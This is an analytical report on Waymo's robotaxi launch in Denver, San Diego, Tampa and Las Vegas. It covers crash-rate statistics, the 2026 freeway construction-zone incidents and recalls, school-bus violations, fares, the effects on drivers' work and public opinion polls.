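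Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately, so it includes them with serious injuries. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Even if Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, there would be about a 6% chance of two or fewer. Quartz reported that analysts also said catastrophic crashes are too rare to judge.

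Waymo cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but a simulation can leave out mistakes that only happen on real roads.

### Applying the rates to Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas

Suppose a new city has 50 cars that each drive 100 miles a day. Over 90 days, they would cover 450,000 miles. The fleet size and daily mileage are assumptions, since Waymo hasn't published either for any of the four cities.

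Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, or 841 fewer crashes, implies that human drivers would have had about 1,026 over the same 271 million miles and Waymo had about 185. That is 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.68 for Waymo. (Waymo's published rates are 3.77 and 0.67, and the difference is rounding.) In 450,000 miles, human drivers would have about 1.7 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 0.3.

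Ninety days would produce too few injury crashes to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Cars that crashed as often as human drivers would have an 18% chance of no injury crashes in that time, while cars matching Waymo's average would have a 26% chance of at least one. Serious crashes are even less useful for comparison, because human drivers would have only about one every two and a half years at this mileage.

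The assumed 100 miles a day may be low. Waymo's total mileage rose by about 51 million miles between March and June, or roughly 140 miles a day for each of about 4,000 cars. At that rate, the 50 cars would drive 630,000 miles, which is still too small a sample, because human drivers would have 2.4 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars would have 0.4.

Waymo's early crash rate in Austin was no guide to its later one, though the two were measured differently. In the IIHS study, Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two police-reportable crashes, which made its rate 3% higher than the human rate. In Waymo's own analysis, after 21 million miles, injury crashes in Austin were 84% below the benchmark. A perfect record in Denver or Tampa this winter would deserve the same skepticism as Austin's early result.

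Atlanta is a better guide to how long it takes to collect useful crash data. Waymo reported statistically significant reductions in injury and airbag crashes there after 5.4 million miles. The 50 cars in the example would need about three years to drive that far, though Waymo will presumably add more. Even that distance was too short to judge serious crashes. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 and Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would also have none about 30% of the time.

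Until local figures are available, the case for expecting similar safety in the new cities depends on how well earlier results held up from one city to another. Atlanta is encouraging because Waymo's crash rate there was close to its rate elsewhere. In Waymo's June announcement, Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, said that consistency across locations supports the conclusions. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to future cities. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, likewise restricted the finding to driverless cars "on a limited scale."

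The existing results seem most likely to apply to San Diego and Tampa. Both cities get almost no snow, and Waymo's cars in San Diego started on the same kind of surface streets that its study covers.

The newer vehicle, the Ojai, makes predictions for even those cities less certain. Most of the 271 million miles came from Jaguars, because the Ojai began carrying the public only shortly before the data end in June. Waymo doesn't publish separate crash rates for the two. It says that splitting the data would leave too few miles for firm conclusions, and that it evaluates each new combination of hardware and software before release. Both points are reasonable, but the public has to trust Waymo's internal tests until the Ojai has a record of its own.

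Denver gets snow, but Waymo acknowledges that its current data include no appreciable snowfall, for its own cars or for human drivers. It has tested in winter conditions elsewhere but hasn't published a driverless crash rate for them. If the cars stop running in bad storms, their crash rate might stay low without showing that they can drive in snow, so a Denver figure would need to come with the number of miles they drove on snowy roads.

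In Las Vegas, the main concern is the crowds on the Strip. Waymo's general answer is that its cars drive millions of miles a week and regularly meet people who step out unexpectedly. The pedestrian results support this, as the cars had seven injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 93. None of the five areas has crowds quite like those on the Strip at 2 a.m., but San Francisco and Los Angeles have many crowded streets, so a complete reversal of the pedestrian results would be surprising. Blocked resort driveways are a separate problem that wouldn't appear in these statistics unless a crash resulted.

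## Recalls, investigations and the freeway halt

On November 11, 2026, California's DMV ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country and recalled what appears to be its whole fleet, including the cars in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas. It had already tried to fix the problem in June. The freeway halt didn't immediately affect riders in those four cities, because Waymo didn't yet take them on freeways.

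Waymo's crash statistics couldn't have revealed that its cars were driving through closed freeway lanes, because the statistics exclude freeways and count only crashes.

### From Phoenix to the California order

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone, and on April 19 five more cars did the same. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars get information about closures and respond to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of those cars, who said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

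Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 cars. It described two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Sometimes the software failed to recognize a construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. A software update was meant to correct both and to slow the car whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Every affected car had the update by June 29. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, though in California the pause seems to have lasted until the end of July.

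The fix did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. The company recorded eight more incidents between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that crews could clear debris. Human drivers stayed behind the patrol vehicles, but a Waymo Jaguar tried to pass them, briefly using the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it. A video of the incident spread widely. Dnistran, in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*, called the incident unrelated to the ban, but DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman named it as one of the reasons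 for the order in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

The DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit five days later, and the order became public on November 17. Groveman said the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The order remains in force until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The order allows driverless service on surface streets, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

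Waymo replied that the incidents on U.S. 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". But the dates suggest that they were clustered. Waymo reported 13 entries into closures in the spring and 11 in the fall, and if the fall count includes all three Burlingame cars, 18 of the 24 happened on four days. The software may have mishandled only a few closures, but when it did, several cars could enter the same one before anyone intervened, which is worse for a road crew than a single careless driver.

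Waymo also seems to have reacted more slowly in November than in May, when it restricted freeway driving within a day. Its cars were still entering closed lanes on November 9, four days after the Burlingame incident. It announced the nationwide halt on November 17, the day the California order became public. It may have imposed smaller restrictions in between.

### The November recalls

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on November 19, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Rivers reported that each applies to 4,488 cars with the fifth- or sixth-generation Waymo Driver. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 cars, but that was the size of the June recall, so someone probably used the June figure by mistake.

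The remedy for closed lanes so far is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix on November 30, and in early December there was no sign of one or of an end to the California order. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable. Outside California, Waymo chose to halt freeway driving itself, so it can resume without the DMV's agreement.

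The hand-signal recall followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The car may therefore have responded to the blocked view as if the officer had left. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before it filed the recall.

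### What the halt changed in the four cities

Before the halt, Waymo offered freeway rides only in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the same five but counts 13 operating areas, not 15. That count may leave out Denver and Las Vegas, where riders still needed an invitation at the end of October. None of the September cities is on the list, so none had freeway rides, including Tampa and Las Vegas, where Waymo hadn't published its policy. The halt can't have made existing trips in the September cities longer.

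The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars, because the sixth generation couldn't yet drive on freeways without a specialist. The November recall also covers the sixth generation, including the Ojais that make up most of the fleet in Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas. For now, the freeway remedy doesn't change public service in these cars, because they weren't taking public riders on freeways.

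The freeway halt matters more for future trips, especially in Denver, where Waymo had planned to add freeways and the airport within months. The 25-mile trip from downtown to the airport would take an hour on ordinary streets, at an average of 25 miles an hour, compared with less than half an hour at freeway speed. Waymo could still start airport service before adding freeways, but many people would choose an Uber.

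In San Diego, Waymo can't add driverless freeway trips until the DMV lifts its order. Las Vegas riders will have to wait longer for trips on Interstate 15, a faster route up the Strip. For now, the hand-signal update matters more to them, because police often direct traffic around big events, and in a crowd something can easily block a car's view of an officer.

### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. Waymo's cars started breaking this rule after an August 2025 software release changed how they predict what other road users will do. The cars were designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, so they drove on to let the bus proceed while its signals were still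 active.

Waymo had deployed the release widely by mid-September. It traced the first known case to September 22. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations between September 25 and November 14. There were no collisions. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a Waymo in Georgia drove around the front of a bus and down its other side, passing close to students who were getting off.

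Texas officials counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says*, 2025). Authorities there asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It had finished updating the cars' software on November 17, and it formally recalled 3,067 of the cars in December.

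On January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the update, an empty Waymo passed a bus that was picking up students in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents and recommends improvements, described the sequence in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

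The recall addressed software that moved cars when it classified them as blocking a bus. It couldn't correct wrong answers from remote workers, so a repeat of the same violation doesn't always mean the first repair failed, although the danger to a child crossing the road is much the same.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The weekly number of incidents could still have dropped sharply, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since the update is much longer. NHTSA withheld the total from its public filing, so outsiders can't calculate whether it did. Waymo says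 it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, a later change may have worked better, though the months without citations include the summer vacation.

### A flooded road and a struck child

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict its service at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It then recalled 3,791 cars of both generations, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy in May, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing it.

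Summer thunderstorms regularly flood streets in Tampa, and a short storm can do the same in Las Vegas. If the restrictions are still in place, riders in both cities may find the service reduced or unavailable during heavy rain. Limiting service is safer than driving into water, but it makes the service less dependable when people most want a car.

On January 23, a Waymo struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for the surroundings, including whether it kept to the speed limit, and how it behaved after the impact. The NTSB is also investigating. A crash count would record one pedestrian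 injury without showing whether a careful driver would have slowed down before the child appeared.

| Problem | Date of events | Events counted | Cars recalled | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing school buses | September to November 2025 | 12 citations | 3,067 | software update by November 17, 2025; NHTSA is reviewing it |
| Child struck near a school | January 23, 2026 | 1 | none reported | none reported; federal investigations opened |
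| Flooded fast road | April 20, 2026 | 1 | 3,791 | limits on where and when cars run; no permanent fix in May |
| Freeway construction zones | April 11 to May 18, 2026 | 13 | 3,871 | software update by June 29 |
| Hand signals at intersections | not published | 1 collision | 4,488 | software update by November 6 |
| Closed freeway lanes | October 1 to November 9, 2026 | 11 | 4,488 | no driverless freeway trips; no permanent fix by November 30 |

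None of these five recalls deals with cars stranded in traffic, as happened in the San Francisco power outage of December 2025 and after the July 4 fireworks. A recall requires a safety defect, and a car that stops safely may not count as having one, even if it blocks a fire engine. By July, NHTSA had asked Waymo about interference with emergency crews. The June update improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so it may not cover scenes like the one on Interstate 280, where police were clearing debris.

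### Why the cases give no rate

These cases can show how the software fails and whether a repair lasts, but not how often failures happen, because nobody has published how many times the cars handled the same situations correctly. For closed lanes, the useful figure would be entries per thousand closures encountered, though even freeway miles would help. The 13 spring entries occurred over 38 days and the 11 fall entries over 40, so the problem looks about as frequent as before. But if Waymo's cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the fall, the June update could have cut the rate per mile by more than half.

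The counts also depend on how incidents are recorded. The Austin bus had cameras to catch passing drivers, so a Waymo that broke the law there was likely to be recorded. Waymo also has data from every car, while a human driver who strays into a closed lane at night usually doesn't report it. This makes human drivers look better by comparison. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the recall report doesn't include the figures.

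None of the official cases with a published location took place in Denver, San Diego, Tampa or Las Vegas. The Las Vegas crash in July and the car stuck on Denver's Colfax Avenue in August both happened before public service began, and neither led to any of these recalls. This is only slightly reassuring, because the four cities had perhaps 2.5% to 5% of Waymo's cars. Even at 5%, a fault that produced 12 citations across the fleet would be expected to produce only 0.6 in those cities.

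Companies have to report stopped cars in California but not in Colorado, so the public might learn that a Waymo had blocked a Denver street for ten minutes only if someone filmed it.

### Whether Waymo expanded too fast

The case against Waymo's pace is fairly strong on timing. When Waymo launched in the four cities in September, NHTSA's first school-bus investigation had been open for almost a year and the Santa Monica investigation for seven months. The school-bus fault was in a release that had passed Waymo's tests and reached most of the fleet before anyone noticed. Waymo also knew that its cars were entering construction zones. It restricted freeway driving twice and updated every car, but cars entered construction zones again within about four months.

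Waymo presents its recalls as a normal part of running a safe service. In Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), a spokesperson said that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior" needs to improve. This view has some merit, because Waymo owns its cars and can repair them without waiting for thousands of owners to respond to a letter. An update also reaches the whole fleet, whereas one human driver learning to stop for a school bus doesn't teach other drivers to do so. Waymo installed the school-bus update in 12 days and the construction-zone update in 13, and it imposed the flood restrictions in a day.

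Waymo's updates can also spread mistakes across a fleet. The August 2025 release introduced a fault across a whole fleet, and five cars in Phoenix misread closures on the same day. Quick repairs reduce this risk only if they work. Waymo's best evidence that they do is the hand-signal update, which is too recent to judge. The school-bus repair is in dispute, and the construction-zone repair failed.

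The failures suggest that Waymo moved too quickly onto freeways, not that it entered new cities too soon. The incidents with published locations, in which cars entered closed lanes, happened in Phoenix and the Bay Area, two of its oldest markets, so a few more months of mapping Tampa or Denver wouldn't have prevented them. Waymo was more careful in the September cities, where it started on surface streets.

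Opening more cities still increases the harm the next bad release could do, since a fault could affect school districts and police forces in 15 metropolitan areas within weeks. Waymo could reduce that risk by trying each release in a few cities for longer before installing it everywhere. It already installs updates in stages, but that process didn't catch the school-bus fault in 2025, and the first known violation came about a week after the release was in wide use.

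## Fares, drivers' work and public opinion

There doesn't seem to be a fare study, an earnings study or an opinion poll for Denver, San Diego, Tampa or Las Vegas, so for now estimates have to rely on data from Waymo's older markets and on national surveys. The best price comparisons for Waymo come from San Francisco, and the most specific complaints about drivers' pay come from Atlanta.

### Fares and waits

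Waymo says its Denver fares are comparable to those of other ride-hailing services. In San Francisco, its fares were higher in 2025. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected nearly 90,000 quotes there from March 25 to April 25 that year and matched them by route and time. CleanTechnica gives the averages as $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft, which makes Waymo 31% more expensive than Uber and 41% more expensive than Lyft.

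Tipping narrows the price difference, because Waymo doesn't accept tips and the quotes presumably exclude them. With a 20% tip, an Uber ride would have cost about $18.70, which reduces the gap from $4.85 to $1.73.

Obi repeated its fare comparison in San Francisco and the South Bay from late November 2025 through January 1, 2026, using nearly 95,000 rides, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). This time it included Tesla, whose average fare was $8.17. Molla, writing for Sherwood News, said this was about half the cost of comparable trips with Waymo, Uber or Lyft. Tesla's cars still had safety drivers, so its low fares can't have come from saving on wages. "About half" is too rough to show whether Waymo's premium had shrunk since the spring.

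Neither study included Zoox, which is the comparison that Las Vegas riders would find most useful.

Waymo had the longest waits of the three services in Obi's first study. By the winter, customers of Waymo, Uber and Lyft waited about three to six minutes on average, while Tesla's waited nearly 16. Waymo had roughly 1,000 cars in the area at the time, and Tesla had about 156. Waymo opened in Denver and Las Vegas with a few dozen cars each, so the Tesla figure may be a better guide to waits there. Invitations tend to shorten waits, however, because they limit how many people can request a car at once.

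At a 31% premium, a trip that costs $15 on Uber would cost almost $20 on Waymo, which some people would still call comparable. Someone in Denver could easily test the claim by requesting quotes for the same trips from Waymo, Uber and Lyft at the same time, and repeating this at different hours for a few weeks. One comparison wouldn't be enough, because all three companies change their fares with demand.

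In Obi's 2025 survey, 70% of people who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft, and 42.7% of all respondents said they would pay a premium of up to $10, according to In Business' *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*. However, people who had already chosen the more expensive service were likely to prefer it, and those who said they would pay $10 more might not do so every day. A tourist taking one ride on the Las Vegas Strip may care less about the premium than a resident going to work.

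### Drivers and taxi trips in Las Vegas

Nevada had 3,900 taxi and limousine employees in February 2026, compared with 10,600 in 2012, according to two data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* (2026). The industry had lost more than 60% of its jobs before Waymo gave its first public ride in the state. Live in the Future, a website that estimates the effects of automation, cites a federal count of 3,250 taxi drivers in the Las Vegas area, who earn an average of $32,310 a year.

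These figures leave out most Uber and Lyft drivers, because they usually work as contractors. Automotive Fleet's *Nev. Ride-Hailing Revenue Now Half of State's Transportation Budget* (2019) reported that state officials counted 42,869 app drivers in Nevada in early 2019. David Newton, a commissioner of the state's transportation regulator, told Nevada Public Radio (2021) that there were about 39,000 before the pandemic and 13,000 to 14,000 after it began.

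The old totals are hard to convert into jobs because many people drive for a few hours a week, and someone registered with both Uber and Lyft may be counted twice. Live in the Future allows for this by assuming the equivalent of 15,000 full-time app drivers in Clark County. That figure is a guess, but no current official count seems to be available for Las Vegas or the other three cities.

Taxi trips are much better documented. The Nevada Independent's *Las Vegas' economy could feel pinch from launch of Amazon's robotaxi service* covers local drivers' worries, and another article from the same outlet gives the annual totals below. The monthly figures come from Nevada Public Radio's *Taxi Ridership On The Decline As Riders Opt For Uber, Lyft* (2016) and the Nevada Taxicab Authority's *September 2025 Statistics* and *November 2025 Statistics* (both 2025).

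| Period | Taxi trips in Clark County | Competition at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | nearly 28 million | before Uber and Lyft became legal |
| November 2016 | more than 1.6 million | about a year after Uber and Lyft became legal |
| 2024 | a little over 13 million | before Zoox opened to the public |
| September 2025 | 1,124,558 | Zoox began free rides |
| November 2025 | 956,125 | Zoox still free |

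Uber and Lyft are the best precedent for how robotaxis could affect taxis. They became legal in Nevada in September 2015, and by November 2016 monthly taxi trips were down nearly 20% from a year earlier. A new competitor can evidently hurt the taxi business quickly if it arrives with thousands of cars. Erin Breen, who directs a road-safety project at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told Las Vegas Weekly that ride-hailing companies basically replaced taxis but that she didn't expect autonomous vehicles to do the same. That seems right for the next year, but the prediction would be much riskier if Tesla, Waymo and Uber came close to the 7,000 robotaxis that Nevada has approved.

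### Why three months can't show an effect on jobs

Taxi trip counts for the months since Waymo opened in Las Vegas don't appear to be public yet. When they are, it will probably still be hard to tell how much Waymo has affected taxis. At the national average of 140 rides per car per week, 40 Waymos would give about 24,000 rides a month. Even if every ride replaced a taxi trip, the loss would equal 2.5% of the November 2025 taxi total, and many rides presumably replaced an Uber, a walk or a bus ride instead.

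Ordinary changes in tourism are larger than that. Las Vegas taxi trips fell 11% in June 2025 and 10.5% in July from a year earlier (Nevada Taxicab Authority, *August 2025 Statistics*, 2025), before any robotaxi company was charging fares in the city. Visitors to the state fell about 9% in the same two months (Travel Nevada, *Discover the Facts 2026 Q1*, 2026), which probably explains most of the drop. Clark County's visitor numbers recovered slightly in early 2026, but its main airport was reporting fewer passengers again by the end of July (Nevada Public Radio, *Zoox robotaxis, airport traffic and Colorado River cuts*, 2026).

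The taxi count is also harder to interpret this fall because passengers can book taxis through ride-hailing apps, under a pilot program that the Nevada Taxicab Authority extended to October 31, 2026. A taxi company could lose passengers to Waymo and gain others from Uber in the same month, and neither change would be visible in the total.

Employment figures are even less sensitive. If a full-time driver gives two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, 40 Waymos do the work of about 70 drivers. The federal figures are rounded to the nearest 100 jobs and change a lot after publication. In January, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis showed an estimate of 4,700 taxi and limousine jobs in the Las Vegas area for December 2025. The revised figure for all of Nevada is 4,000, so the revision must have removed at least 700 jobs from the Las Vegas estimate, ten times the number Waymo's opening fleet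 could have replaced.

Most of the affected people wouldn't be in those figures anyway, because an app driver who loses fares to robotaxis usually doesn't lose a job on a particular date. The driver waits longer between passengers, earns, say, $700 a week instead of $800, and either works more hours or gradually stops driving.

Waymo's effect will also become harder to separate from other companies' effects, now that Zoox charges for rides and Motional has removed its safety drivers.

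Robotaxis could take over much more of drivers' work at the fleet sizes Nevada has approved. By the same calculation, Waymo's first-year limit of 1,000 cars would do the work of 1,750 full-time drivers, or about 12% of the assumed 15,000 app drivers. The 7,000 cars approved across all companies would do the work of more than 12,000. This assumes that every company's cars are as busy as Waymo's and that robotaxis create no new trips, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

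Uber and Lyft already have the data needed to measure how robotaxis affect drivers. Researchers could look at drivers' hourly earnings after expenses and the time they spend waiting for a fare, before and after robotaxis arrive. They could compare drivers who work mostly inside Waymo's service area with those who work mostly outside it, then make the same comparison in a similar city without robotaxis. In Las Vegas, they would also need to adjust for visitor numbers. Atlanta would be a better place to start, because Waymo has operated there since June 2025 and Uber's app assigns trips to both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

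### What drivers' groups want

The evidence from Atlanta so far is mostly testimony. The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members have had lower pay, fewer fares and longer gaps between rides since Waymo arrived. Landymore (2026), in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, reports that the union has collected no hard data and relies on complaints and screenshots of earnings shared in a group chat. Drivers are more likely to post a screenshot after a bad week than after a normal one. Pay could also have fallen because more people started driving or because Uber changed its rates. The complaint is plausible, since Waymo's cars take trips from the same app, but the screenshots can't show how much of the decline Waymo caused.

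In August, the union asked Atlanta's city council for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for job training and other help for drivers. It also wants to ban robotaxis from picking up passengers at the airport. The fee would raise little while fleets are small. At $1 a ride, 40 cars in Las Vegas would bring in about $290,000 a year. Revenue would grow as robotaxis gave more rides and more drivers needed help.

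State law prevents Las Vegas and Tampa from adopting such a fee themselves. An airport ban would be easier in Las Vegas, but the county's aviation department has already allowed Zoox and Waymo in, so drivers would be asking it to reverse that decision.

The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers and other workers, want a human operator in every driverless car and truck. Tom Mari, a regional Teamsters leader quoted by MotorBiscuit, accused Waymo and its competitors of trying to "get rich by destroying the livelihoods of millions of workers". The union's proposal would protect some driving jobs, but it would also end driverless service, which many passengers like for its privacy and predictability. In Nevada, the Teamsters (2025) supported a narrower bill that would have required a trained operator in commercial vehicles weighing more than 26,000 pounds and would not have affected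 robotaxis.

Arjun Lal drives for Uber and Lyft in Las Vegas and helps lead the Justice for App Workers coalition. When Zoox opened in 2025, he said in Teamsters Joint Council 42's *Las Vegas’ economy could feel pinch from launch of Amazon’s robotaxi service* that robotaxi revenue goes to wherever the companies are located. This is partly right. Uber's share of a fare also leaves Las Vegas, but the driver's share mostly stays. Waymo has no driver to pay, and its local spending goes to things like depots, electricity and the wages of people who clean and repair the cars.

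Live in the Future puts the annual earnings at risk in the area at $630 million. That is the estimated pay of all taxi and app drivers, so they would lose that much only if all of them stopped earning. At $20 a ride, 40 Waymos would take in less than $6 million a year, or about 1% of that total.

A local campaign called Keep Vegas Human asked city and state leaders to review the effects on workers and safety before allowing more robotaxis. *Robotaxis Partnering With Uber in Las Vegas This Summer*, an update to its petition from March 2026, also calls for "reasonable limits on automation" but doesn't propose a maximum number of cars. The taxi companies have focused on safety and unequal regulation. Jonathan Schwartz, who runs the largest cab company in southern Nevada, told News From The States that he wasn't confident his drivers and their passengers would be safe on the same streets as driverless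 Teslas. He was not talking about Waymo, whose safety record is much better documented.

### The case for jobs and access

Waymo and its supporters promise safer travel, more choice and economic growth. In Waymo's September 1 announcement, Governor Polis called the Denver launch a "significant investment", but neither he nor the company said how many local jobs it would create. A robotaxi fleet needs cleaners, mechanics, charging staff and roadside crews, but the business makes sense only if each ride takes far fewer paid hours than one with a human driver. The new jobs are therefore unlikely to replace all the lost driving work, although cheaper rides could eventually lead people to take more trips.

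The argument about access is stronger because it doesn't depend on the number of jobs. Blind riders such as Julia Cardenas no longer have to worry about a driver refusing their dogs. Laura Streed of AARP Florida, which represents older people, said Waymo would help those who no longer want to drive but still want to get out of the house. Even a small fleet can make a difference to them. But a retired person on a fixed income may not be able to pay San Francisco's premium several times a week.

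Streed and Cardenas gave no figures on how many older or blind people use the service. It would help to know how often they ride, whether they make trips they would otherwise have skipped, and how many give up because they need help getting to the car.

### Public opinion

Most Americans say they would not be comfortable riding in a driverless car. In *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, 2026. In the survey, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable, including 43% who chose "not at all". Another 16% said somewhat comfortable, and 7% said extremely or very comfortable.

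Among people who had already ridden in one, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not. Riding probably reassures some people, and the reporters who tried Waymo in Denver found the cars cautious. But people who were already comfortable are also more likely to order a robotaxi, so the gap can't all be due to the ride. Only about 250 people, or 5% of the sample, had ridden in one, so the margin of error for that group is at least six percentage points. A survey that asked the same people before and after their first ride would be much more informative.

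Estimates of how many people have ridden in a self-driving car range from 5% to 10%. Batur and Pendyala's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* reports about 7%, based on a University of Texas survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. Gallup found about 10%, according to Gizmodo. Some respondents may have counted rides in a Tesla using driver assistance, which would inflate the number.

The public also disagrees with Waymo's crash data. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 adult citizens from May 1 to 5, 61% said a car driven by an average person was safer and 11% chose a driverless car. But the poll asked about driverless cars in general, and people could reasonably be less sure about companies that have published less data than Waymo.

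Some of the public shares drivers' worries. In an earlier YouGov poll, also titled *Driverless Cars*, 43% expected driverless cars to have a negative effect on the job market and 9% a positive one. Opinion was more evenly split on the environment, with 22% expecting a positive effect and 20% a negative one.

Three in four Americans think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation, according to the University of Texas's TBD National Center, but Colorado, Florida and Nevada have left their cities little say. The same share want to be able to take control of an autonomous car if something goes wrong, but Waymo asks passengers not to touch the wheel.

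DHM Research, a polling firm, surveyed 666 adults nationwide from April 2 to 9, 2026, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. Neiss reports that people in the West were more comfortable than others with the idea of riding in a driverless car, which may help Waymo in Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas. People were most comfortable on roads with low speed limits, the kind Waymo started on in its new cities. They were least comfortable in snow and ice, so some Denver residents may be willing to take a Waymo in September but not in January.

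Pew, YouGov and DHM conducted their 2026 polls before the September launches and before California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November. Opinion in the four cities could have moved in either direction since then, as more people have seen or used the cars and more have read about the recalls.
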